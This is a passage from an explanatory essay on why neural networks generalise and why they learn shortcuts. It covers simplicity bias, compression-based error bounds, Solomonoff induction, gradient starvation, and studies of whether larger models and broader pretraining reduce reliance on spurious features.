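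Real labels are very different from random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and of several tables of data. For most of these datasets, the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list of the labels, even counting the bits needed to store the network. This would be extraordinarily unlikely for random labels.

They also tested whether a network's preference extends beyond the data it was designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions were wrong, but it still generalised well.

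Language models prefer simple sequences too. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured the simple ones more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, but training cannot be the only source of a preference for simplicity. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive strings, such as 0101010101, far more often than would happen by chance, although repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity.

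### What a short rule guarantees

The mathematical support for this view is a bound on how many more errors a rule can make on new cases than on its training examples. It takes four steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a code for writing down rules, in which no rule's code is the beginning of another's. Give a rule with a code of K bits the weight 2⁻ᴷ. The weights of all the rules then add up to at most 1.
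2. Consider a single rule and n examples, drawn independently from one source. The chance that the rule's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
3. Allow each rule a chance of δ × 2⁻ᴷ of misleading us in this way. The chance that any rule at all does so is then at most δ.
4. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ and solve for ε.

The result holds for every rule at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

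true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a network's rule compresses to 10,000 bits, there are a million training examples, and δ is 0.01. Then K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Their sum divided by two million is about 0.00347, and the square root of that is about 0.059. If the rule makes no errors in training, we can be 99% confident that it gets at most 5.9% of new cases wrong. (An ordinary compressed file needs a few extra bits to mark where it ends, but here they hardly change the result.)

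If the million yes-or-no labels are random, a rule that reproduces them all needs about a million bits, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.59 on the error rate. The bound is useless here, because guessing has an error rate of 0.5. The bound therefore distinguishes the network that learned from the one that memorised, although both have a training error of zero and the same set of candidate rules. This is Wilson's reply to Zhang and colleagues, who had argued that a good measure of generalisation must separate real labels from random ones.

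The bound can also give useful numbers for real networks. Wilson cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% confidence. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. One likely reason is that many of their weights can change without affecting the output, so those weights don't have to be stored precisely.

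However, like the guarantee for a fixed set of candidates, the bound covers only new cases from the same source. "Sunshine means a tank" is a very short rule, so with enough photographs the bound would hold for it on the army's two days, but not for tanks under cloud. Goldblum and colleagues explicitly distinguish this kind of failure from the one they discuss. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a hard problem may even be a warning sign of a shortcut.

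### Turning the preference down

The bound also doesn't explain why training would find a short rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the reason in the networks themselves. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations.) They used tasks small enough to analyse in detail. Each input was seven binary digits, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They wrote each rule as a string of its 128 answers and measured its complexity with a method related to zip-file compression.

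They gave an untrained network random weights a hundred million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halved a rule's probability. But each extra bit also doubles the number of rules, so the two effects cancel out. The table shows why the strength of the preference matters so much:

| Complexity K | Number of rules, about 2ᴷ | Combined weight if each rule has weight 2⁻ᴷ | Combined weight if each rule has weight 2^(−K/2) |
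|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1 | about 1 million |

In the third column, the few simple rules together have as much weight as the many complex ones. In the last column, each simple rule is still much more likely than each complex one, but the complex rules together have more weight because there are so many of them.

Earlier studies had found a similar preference but could not change it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested the networks on the other 64.

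When the correct rule was simple, the networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weak one. Even the weak preference made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this was not enough to outweigh the number of complex rules. A third learner with no preference picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted the training examples, and did no better than chance. When the correct rule was very complex, all three did badly.

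This is the best evidence that the preference itself matters, because the researchers varied it while every learner fitted the same examples perfectly. Wide starting weights could affect training in other ways. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' rules would be. They multiplied the untrained network's probability for each level of complexity by the chance that a rule of that complexity fits the examples. The predictions matched well, which suggests that most of the preference is there before training starts.

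The researchers found the same pattern with digits and photographs. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images did worse on held-out images when their starting weights were drawn from a wider distribution. These tasks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is weaker.

Mingard and colleagues ask why such flexible networks generalise at all, and leave aside what makes one working network better than another. They do not think simplicity explains everything about networks, and they suspect much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further preferences that the training procedure adds.

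### Sutton's argument from history

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is about computation rather than simplicity. He argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake methods that depend on human knowledge of the task. Ebtekar and colleagues quote his warning that programs built around "how we think we think" do not succeed in the long run. One of Sutton's examples is computer vision, where engineers used to design by hand the features a program should look for in a picture. Convolutional networks, which assume much less, did far better.

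Ebtekar and colleagues add that convolutional networks have since largely given way to networks with even weaker assumptions. Many of these are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer is not built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. But Wilson reports that trained transformers can be even more consistent than convolutional networks in how they treat a pattern across positions, so they can learn this property from data without designers building it in.

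The random-label study contains a good counterexample, at least for small collections. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network without convolution, which had slightly more weights than the convolutional one. It also fitted all the real training labels, but got only 52.39% of the held-out pictures right, compared with 85.75% for the convolutional network. Both networks may well have preferred simple rules, but with 50,000 pictures to learn from, convolution's built-in assumptions about images raised accuracy by 33 percentage points.

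Goldblum and colleagues found that the better design depends on the amount of data. A small convolutional network did better on CIFAR-10, and a large transformer did better on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. They then combined the two, with a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one fitted the data better. The combination did well on both datasets. This supports Sutton's "in the long run", but a hospital with a few thousand X-rays of its own may never collect enough data for the large network to do better.

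### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious version of the simplicity view is a predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives every possible computer program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. It then drops the programs that conflict with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits that predicts a 1 and one of 15 bits that predicts a 0. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

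This method, called Solomonoff induction, has a strong guarantee. Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it gives the actual outcome a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. Over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about L bits more than any rival that a program of L bits can describe. This is because the rival is one of the predictors it combines, so the combined probability of the sequence is never less than 2⁻ᴸ times the rival's.

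The predictor cannot run on a computer, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce another digit. It also depends on the programming language, since the grue rule is shorter than the green one in a language with a one-letter command for "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues concede that simplicity seems to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

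They propose to replace simplicity with accessibility, which is how short the instructions for producing something can be, given the information someone already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a compressed file of it is shorter, a command that downloads it is shorter still, and the title is enough for somebody who knows the play by heart. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner can already draw on. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can look up this information, so a long program counts as short if a short command can fetch it.

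They prove that a rival can beat this predictor by no more than the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the store, plus a fixed allowance. For example, a rival whose code contained next year's football results could easily beat it at predicting them. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. An engineer therefore cannot expect to build a much better predictor from what she already has.

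Ebtekar and colleagues justify the preference for simplicity differently from Goldblum and colleagues. They accept that real data have a simple structure that networks share, but object that justifying the preference this way relies on past success, which cannot be the original source of a bias. Their own argument shows only that no realistic alternative would do much better. It does not guarantee accurate predictions, since the world could stop being regular tomorrow.

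The guarantee applies only to predictions in the form of probabilities. If the predictor has to predict either 0 or 1 each time, Putnam's construction again gives a sequence on which it is always wrong, although one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

Accessibility also depends on background knowledge. If a learner has only the army's photographs, "sunshine" may be the shortest rule that fits them. A learner that also has a large library of pictures and texts about armies needs only a few words to point to everything the library contains about tanks. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest thinking similarly about classifiers that recognise waterbirds by the water. If an ideal predictor with the same information would also rely on the water, the algorithm is not at fault, and people should find out what they know that the training data lack. Nobody can run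 the ideal predictor, so in practice people would have to estimate what it would do.

### Whether simplicity explains anything

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that any of this explains why learning works. His main objection is that every preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. A standard conversion turns a probability of a half into a code length of one bit, a quarter into two bits, and so on. Suppose one learner starts by giving "sunshine" a probability of a half and "a tank" a quarter, and another does the reverse. Each prefers the rule that has the shorter code under its own starting probabilities. Both therefore prefer simple rules in this sense, so a preference for simplicity does not explain why they disagree.

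Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can run in another through a translator of fixed length. A 1,000-bit translator hardly matters for a sequence of a billion digits, but it can easily reverse which of two short rules counts as simpler. There is also no upper limit on how long a translator might be.

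Sterkenburg also questions the idea that modern networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal. Any predictor that can run on a computer counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit, so the claim is true of bad predictors as well as good ones. And none of the approximations eventually succeeds on every sequence that a program can generate, which is the property that made the ideal attractive.

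He adds that this eventual success comes from giving every computable predictor some weight, not from favouring simplicity. That is true in the long run, but the weights still determine how much a learner loses along the way. A predictor with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ can outperform the learner by at most 10 bits, while one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ could outperform it by a million bits, which may be more than the whole data set contains.

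Ebtekar and colleagues, who wrote six months later and cite Sterkenburg, have an answer to the problem of languages. The store can include every programming language that the learner has, so a program in any of them needs only a short extra pointer to its language. That works for languages people use, and a language with a special command for "grue" gets no advantage unless somebody already has that language. But Sterkenburg's point about approximations still applies, because the guarantee is for a predictor that nobody can run. Accessibility could also become as empty as simplicity if researchers decide only afterwards what information a network could draw on, because they could then describe any success as a preference for accessible rules.

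The experiments are less vulnerable to Sterkenburg's main objection, because they don't depend on the word "simple". Mingard and colleagues used a specific compression method and report that other measures of complexity gave similar results. The bound requires researchers to choose a code before they see the data, so they can't give a memorised list a short code afterwards. These results could have turned out differently. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between networks, a common compression method and real data is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating that method as a stand-in for a universal kind of simplicity. He thinks researchers still need to find out which kinds of data suit this preference.

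Sterkenburg is right that the word "simplicity" alone explains nothing, and Ebtekar and colleagues come close to saying so themselves. The remaining dispute is whether one preference works across most real problems or whether networks have several useful biases that happen to share a name. Researchers could test this by choosing a single measure of complexity in advance and using it to predict which of several new tasks, from fields as different as chemistry and speech, an untrained network will learn from fewer examples. If the same measure succeeded across many fields and types of network, that would be a good reason to speak of a general preference. If each type of network needed its own measure, it would be better to follow Sterkenburg's advice and study each bias separately.

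Testing the claim about accessibility requires a different experiment. Researchers could give two copies of a model different libraries, write down which rules each library makes easier to describe, and then train both copies on the same ambiguous examples. If each copy learned the rule that was easier to describe with its own library, that would support the claim. If the libraries made no difference, real networks would be a poor match for Ebtekar and colleagues' ideal, though the theorem would still be true.

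## Whether a preference for simple features causes shortcuts

"Sunshine means a tank" is a very simple rule. Mingard and colleagues argue that networks generalise well because they prefer simple rules, a preference called simplicity bias. If they are right, the same preference could explain why a network would learn to detect the weather instead of the tanks. Others would blame the photographs. None of them showed a tank under cloud, so training on them could not correct a network that began by relying on the weather.

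### A model with two weights

A model small enough to train by hand shows how a shortcut can win. It receives two numbers for each photograph. Brightness is +3 on the sunny day and −3 on the cloudy one. The tank signal is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't. In the army's photographs, both numbers always have the same sign as the label. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

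score = b × brightness + t × tank signal

It converts the score into a probability that the picture shows a tank, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and answers "tank" if the score is positive. This is a logistic model, and its usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Each step of gradient descent then changes the weights like this:

- b grows by step size × p × 3
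- t grows by step size × p × 1

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. Pictures without tanks push the weights the same way as pictures with tanks, because their inputs and their label are all negative. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.1, training begins as follows:

| Step | b | t | Brightness's part of the score | Tank's part of the score | p |
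|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 24% |

The weight on brightness stays three times the weight on the tank, however long training lasts. The brightness input is also three times as large, so for a picture of a tank in sunshine, brightness contributes nine times as much to the score as the tank does, or 90% of the total.

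The model correctly classifies every held-out photograph from the same two days. For a tank under cloud, the two parts have opposite signs and the brightness part is larger in magnitude, so the model outputs "no tank". For an empty wood in sunshine, it outputs "tank". Its accuracy is therefore 50% if the weather is random and 0% if the weather is reversed.

If we instead record brightness as +1/3 or −1/3, the photographs contain the same information, but t grows three times as fast as b. The tank then supplies 90% of the score, and the model is right in any weather. (With brightness at +1 or −1, the two parts of the score would cancel out whenever they disagreed.) The choice of scale decides which rule the model learns, so it is an inductive bias, even if the person who chose it didn't think of it as one.

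### Why the tank signal stays weak

Once the score for the right answer reaches 5, p is only 0.67%, and each photograph changes the weights about a seventy-fifth as much as it did at the start. At that point t is 0.5, whereas a model that received only the tank signal would have had to raise t to 5 to reach the same score. Brightness has made the photographs easy to classify, so little error is left from which the model could learn about tanks.

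*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proved that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features differ in strength and training links them.

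The paper also gives a small example in which a real network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved groups of points using both their horizontal and vertical positions. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not make it use the vertical position as well. According to the paper, starvation can also be useful if the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that might lead to overfitting.

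### A few photographs that break the link

Suppose that in 10% of the army's photographs the weather and the tanks don't match. These exceptions push b down, but there are too few of them to matter at first. On the first step b grows by 2.4 for every 1 that t grows, and the model gets every exception wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for the shortcut to dominate in a model of this kind:

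shortcut's strength × (2 × share of examples where it agrees with the label − 1) > intended feature's strength

With strengths of 3 and 1, this is true whenever the weather matches the label in more than two-thirds of the photographs.

But this lead does not last in the two-weight model. The ordinary photographs soon have a small p and hardly change the weights, while the exceptions, which the model still gets wrong, change them a lot. Brightness's part of the score settles at about 1.1, the tank's part keeps growing, and the model eventually classifies every photograph correctly. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes the same explanation for why capable networks can overcome a shortcut after first relying on it.

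The exceptions have this effect only if the model can't deal with them in some other way. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, with one input that always matched the label and a shortcut, ten times as large, that matched it 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model fitted all the training examples, but it got less than 40% right when the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. In the long run, this kind of training tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every example with a certain minimum score. Because the shortcut was a large input, it needed only a small weight.

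The same paper removes the shortcut without changing the data. It changes the measure of error so that training pushes all examples towards the same score for the right answer. In the two-weight model, an ordinary photograph scores 3b + t and an exception scores t − 3b. The scores are equal only if b is zero, which leaves the tank as the only feature. The shortcut is therefore partly due to the learner, because another learner does better with the same examples. But if there were no exceptions, every photograph would score 3b + t whatever the weights were, and the new measure would not favour the tank.

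### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The two-weight model favours large inputs, which is not quite the same as favouring simple rules. "Sunshine" and "a tank" are equally simple in it, since each takes one number and one weight. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, varied simplicity itself, measured by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. One of their features needed a single cut-off. In the others, the two classes alternated in five bands, which required four cut-offs. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

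The networks relied entirely on the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. Scrambling all the complex features made no difference to the predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature and retrained with the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex features and got 100% right. The networks could therefore learn the complex features from these data, but didn't while an easier one was available.

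The result was the same with pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these experiments, the simple feature predicted the training labels as well as the complex ones did. Shah and colleagues also tried making the simple feature less reliable, so that it alone allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept using the simple feature and got about 95% of held-out examples right. The preference for simple features therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift, and it can't be blamed only on training data in which the features always agree. However, classes that alternate in five bands are an artificial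 kind of complexity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions apply more widely.

### A proof for a network that must combine two inputs

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network has to learn XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input alone helps predict the answer, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, matches the answer in all but a small share of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

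Training has two main phases. In the first, the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially and soon determines nearly every answer. In the second, the response grows more slowly because the network already gets most examples right, but it is now strong enough to suppress the learning of XOR. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy tends towards 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the answer and towards 0% on the others. This happens with roughly the number of training examples that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

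The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays fixed, the outcome can be different. In simulations with enough exceptions, several of the network's units eventually learned XOR, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with a calculation for a single idealised unit. If λ is the share of exceptions, the shortcut's part of the score levels off at ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the response to XOR then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ). The formulas give these values:

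| Share of exceptions | Level of the shortcut's part | Growth rate of the XOR response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 |

When 0.1% of the training examples are exceptions, the XOR response grows about 29 times more slowly than when 10% are. An engineer who stopped training at the usual time might never see it. So the learner determines which feature is learned first, but the data strongly affect how long the shortcut remains dominant.

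### Features that are easy to use

Real shortcuts are rarely perfect, and a sensible learner should give an imperfect feature some weight if it helps. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore compared networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. They distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In their main experiments, the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut was no more accurate, but the shortcut was the larger of the two inputs.

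Networks with a hidden layer often relied on the shortcut much more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones. If the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even when it was the less reliable feature. Linear models showed little of this bias.

That seems to contradict the two-weight model, which is linear and relies more on the larger input. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues used noisy features. Neither feature was always right, so a single combination of weights gave the lowest error. Tripling the size of an input cuts its best weight to a third and leaves the predictions unchanged. In the two-weight model, infinitely many combinations classify every photograph correctly, and the scale of the inputs determines which one training reaches.

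Hermann and colleagues found the same bias with pictures. When a standard image network classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it favoured the colour of the larger shape even when that colour was less reliable. With the bird pictures from Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. They classified the birds better when the researchers made the bird larger, covered parts of the background or removed its colour. Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts because they usually fill more of the picture than the object does.

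Features can be easy to use for reasons other than size. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training picture of CIFAR-10, using the same position and colour for all pictures of a class. They chose each position and colour so that the changed pixel would differ strongly and consistently from the original. A network trained on these pictures got 15.56% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 94.01% after training on unaltered pictures.

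### How long a simple rule remains the better choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. A learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per example to record the labels, given the rule

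Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the rule "sunshine" and 1,000 bits to describe what a tank looks like. If the sunshine rule is wrong for 10% of the photographs, recording the labels takes another 0.47 bits per photograph. The tank rule is always right, so the labels need no extra bits. After about 2,000 photographs, the tank rule gives the shorter total description. If the sunshine rule is wrong for only 1%, this takes about 11,800 photographs, and if there are no exceptions, the sunshine rule always gives the shorter description.

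Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. They varied how reliable and how complex the clues were, and compared the number of examples at which the theory predicted a network would switch rules with the number at which it did. The correlation was 0.976. However, they measured a rule's complexity by how many examples a network of this kind needs to learn it. The theory therefore predicts well which rule a network will learn, but it doesn't show that the rules measured as simpler are simple in any sense independent of the network.

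The experiments also included a case in which a preference for simple features prevented a shortcut. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network had to learn many different ones, and they would not have been reliable under new conditions. The network used the digit when it had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when it had much more. A preference for simple features therefore causes shortcuts when the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, and protects against them when the shortcut is more complex.

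### Changing the preference

If simplicity bias causes shortcuts, changing the bias should change which feature a network uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed the bias by altering the activation function, the calculation that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, and earlier work had found that it contributes a good deal to simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues let a program adjust the function's shape for each task.

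The new functions were hardly better than ReLU for classifying images, and one of them closely resembled a function already in wide use. They helped a lot on other tasks. Networks often do worse on tables of data than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of cut-offs, but the new functions closed that gap across 16 real datasets. One shared function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5% across 22 tasks such as addition that wraps round like a clock. The better networks had generally learned more complex rules, so a simplicity bias is not always an advantage, even when the data contain no shortcut.

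Teney and colleagues also trained networks on pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label. A network with ReLU activations relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A network with a different activation function relied more on the photograph. Both were trained on the same pictures, so the preference for simple features must have made the difference.

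But the program had chosen this function by testing networks on pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the choice depended on people who knew which half of the picture mattered. With enough further training, the network still came to rely mainly on the digit.

### The case against the data

The opposing argument is that a preference for simple features can only do harm if the data allow a shortcut. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), a model can learn a shortcut when irrelevant conditions, such as the camera angle, are statistically linked to the task in the training data. The paper attributes such links in robot data to collections assembled from several parts that have little variety within them and differ greatly from one another. The army's collection is an extreme case, with two parts and one kind of weather in each. A network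 that preferred complex rules would have been no safer with these photographs, because it might have learned the pattern of shadows instead.

This argument is right about the tank photographs, but it doesn't explain why networks so often learn a shortcut instead of the intended feature. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) kept a network's size fixed and found that it relied more on the shortcut as the real task became harder. When the task was easy, the network did not rely on the shortcut even though the two features were strongly linked, so a link in the data is not enough to produce a shortcut.

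*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that a preference for simple features can do harm even when the data contain equal numbers from each group and no obvious shortcut, because one group may be harder for a network to learn than another.

People, like neural networks, tend to start with the simple rule. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants who had to learn a rule with exceptions usually learned the rule before the exceptions. This tendency was much weaker when the training progressed from simple to complex cases.

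### Experiments that would separate the two causes

A shortcut usually needs both causes, so neither can be assigned a percentage of the blame. In the two-weight model, either rescaling the brightness or adding exceptions is enough to make the model rely more on the tank than on the brightness. But researchers can measure the effect of each cause while keeping the other fixed.

Researchers could measure how much the learner contributes to the shortcut by training several kinds of network on the same photographs, including a small share of exceptions (tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine), and then increasing that share step by step. The number of exceptions a network needs before it recognises tanks in any weather would measure its preference for simple features. If one design needed 20 and another 2,000, the difference would be due to the learner. If they all needed about the same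 number, collecting better data would be more useful than redesigning the network.

Another experiment would leave the link between weather and tanks unchanged but make the tanks large and the difference in light faint. If the network then learned to recognise the tanks, it had earlier relied on the weather because that feature was easier to use. Both experiments would need the control that Shah and colleagues used, in which the shortcut is absent. If a network can't learn to recognise tanks even without the shortcut, it has too few examples or an unsuitable design, and we can infer little from its failure about whether it prefers simple features.

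Zech and colleagues have already done the part of such an experiment that varies the data. They made five sets of real X-rays that differed in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each of two hospitals, but kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same. The remaining part would be to train networks with different activation functions or measures of error on each set.

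## Whether larger models and broader training remove shortcuts

Most engineers take a model already trained on millions of pictures and train it a little further on their own pictures, rather than redesigning the network's activation function or photographing their subjects again. The initial training, called pretraining, may protect against shortcuts.

Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that larger models and broader training remove shortcuts. ImageNet, for example, has a thousand classes, photographed by many people in many places with many cameras, so a shortcut that separates two classes doesn't help with most of the others. A network that could detect only ten levels of brightness could give at most ten different answers, so if the thousand classes were equally common, it would be right at most 1% of the time. To do better, it would have to learn shapes. Branwen expects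 further training on varied pictures to keep weakening any shortcut that works for only one category.

A pretrained network also starts the army's task able to detect edges and shapes, so it is less likely to rely on brightness when somebody trains it on a few hundred tank photographs. Engineers often freeze its early layers, which keeps the new training from turning them into brightness detectors.

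Later results give some support to the idea that broader training reduces reliance on shortcuts. BiT, which was trained on many more pictures than ResNet-50, made far fewer errors on ObjectNet's unusual photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network relied on the background even though it could recognise the birds, so having the right features does not by itself prevent a network from using shortcuts.

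Pretraining on captioned pictures also lets users name the intended feature in words. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. To find tanks, a user writes "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of an empty wood", and the model picks the text whose list is closer to the picture's. The model needs no training on the army's photographs, and the web contains pictures of tanks in all kinds of weather.

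The argument's weak point is that a cue can be useful without solving the whole task. If bright pictures are slightly more likely to show beaches than caves, a network that recognises shapes can still do a little better by also using brightness. A huge collection also has its own regularities, and adding pictures that share them will not remove them.

### Accuracy, gaps and reliance

The claim that scale cures shortcuts can mean that average accuracy rises, that the gap between easy and misleading cases shrinks, or that the model stops using the shortcut. Suppose the army tests three detectors on 1,000 photographs, 900 with the usual weather and 100 with the weather reversed:

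| Detector | Usual weather | Reversed weather | All photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 40% | 85% | 50 points |
| Large | 98% | 48% | 93% | 50 points |
| Small, retrained on better photographs | 88% | 80% | 87% | 8 points |

The large detector has the best average, but its gap is as wide as the small one's. The gap doesn't directly measure how much a detector relies on the weather, because tanks may be harder to see under cloud, which would produce a gap even in a detector that ignored the weather. The direct test is to change only the weather in a picture and see whether the detector's answer changes, as with the swapped markers on the X-rays.

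### Image-text models of different sizes

Average accuracy usually rises with size. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 29,386 questions about pictures to 19 public models with 1 billion to 241 billion weights. The largest model in each family was best or nearly best on most collections of questions. Within individual types of question, however, there were 375 cases in which a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one. These cases made up only 3.6% of the comparisons, and some would occur by chance.

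A few of the differences were large, though. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights got 84% of jigsaw questions right, while a related model with 30 billion got 60%. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time, so it is "larger" only in a loose sense. None of these questions tested for a known shortcut.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models for shortcuts. They measured average accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the worst-performing group in two other datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. The misleading feature in CelebA is gender, because few of the blond people in its portraits are men. UrbanCars has two misleading features, the background and an added object. Each picture shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such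 as a traffic light or a cow.

The first two rows of the table give rank correlations between model size and accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that a larger model was always more accurate than a smaller one, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of the part that processes pictures.

| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
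|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average effect of a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models were better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars they were better in 12 and worse in 13, so the average loss reflects the size of some drops rather than their frequency. Larger size clearly didn't remove shortcuts, though these results don't establish that it makes them worse.

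Average accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing a model. Three of the models got between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but their worst-group scores on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

The training pictures mattered more consistently. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. The two averages come from different kinds of network, so filtering may not explain the whole difference, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute all of it to filtering. Comparisons that varied only the training collection found a difference in the same direction.

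A low worst-group score can have causes other than a shortcut. A model that answers "country car" too often, whatever the background, will also do badly in some groups. The largest of these models had 3.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

### Misleading details in SpuriVerse

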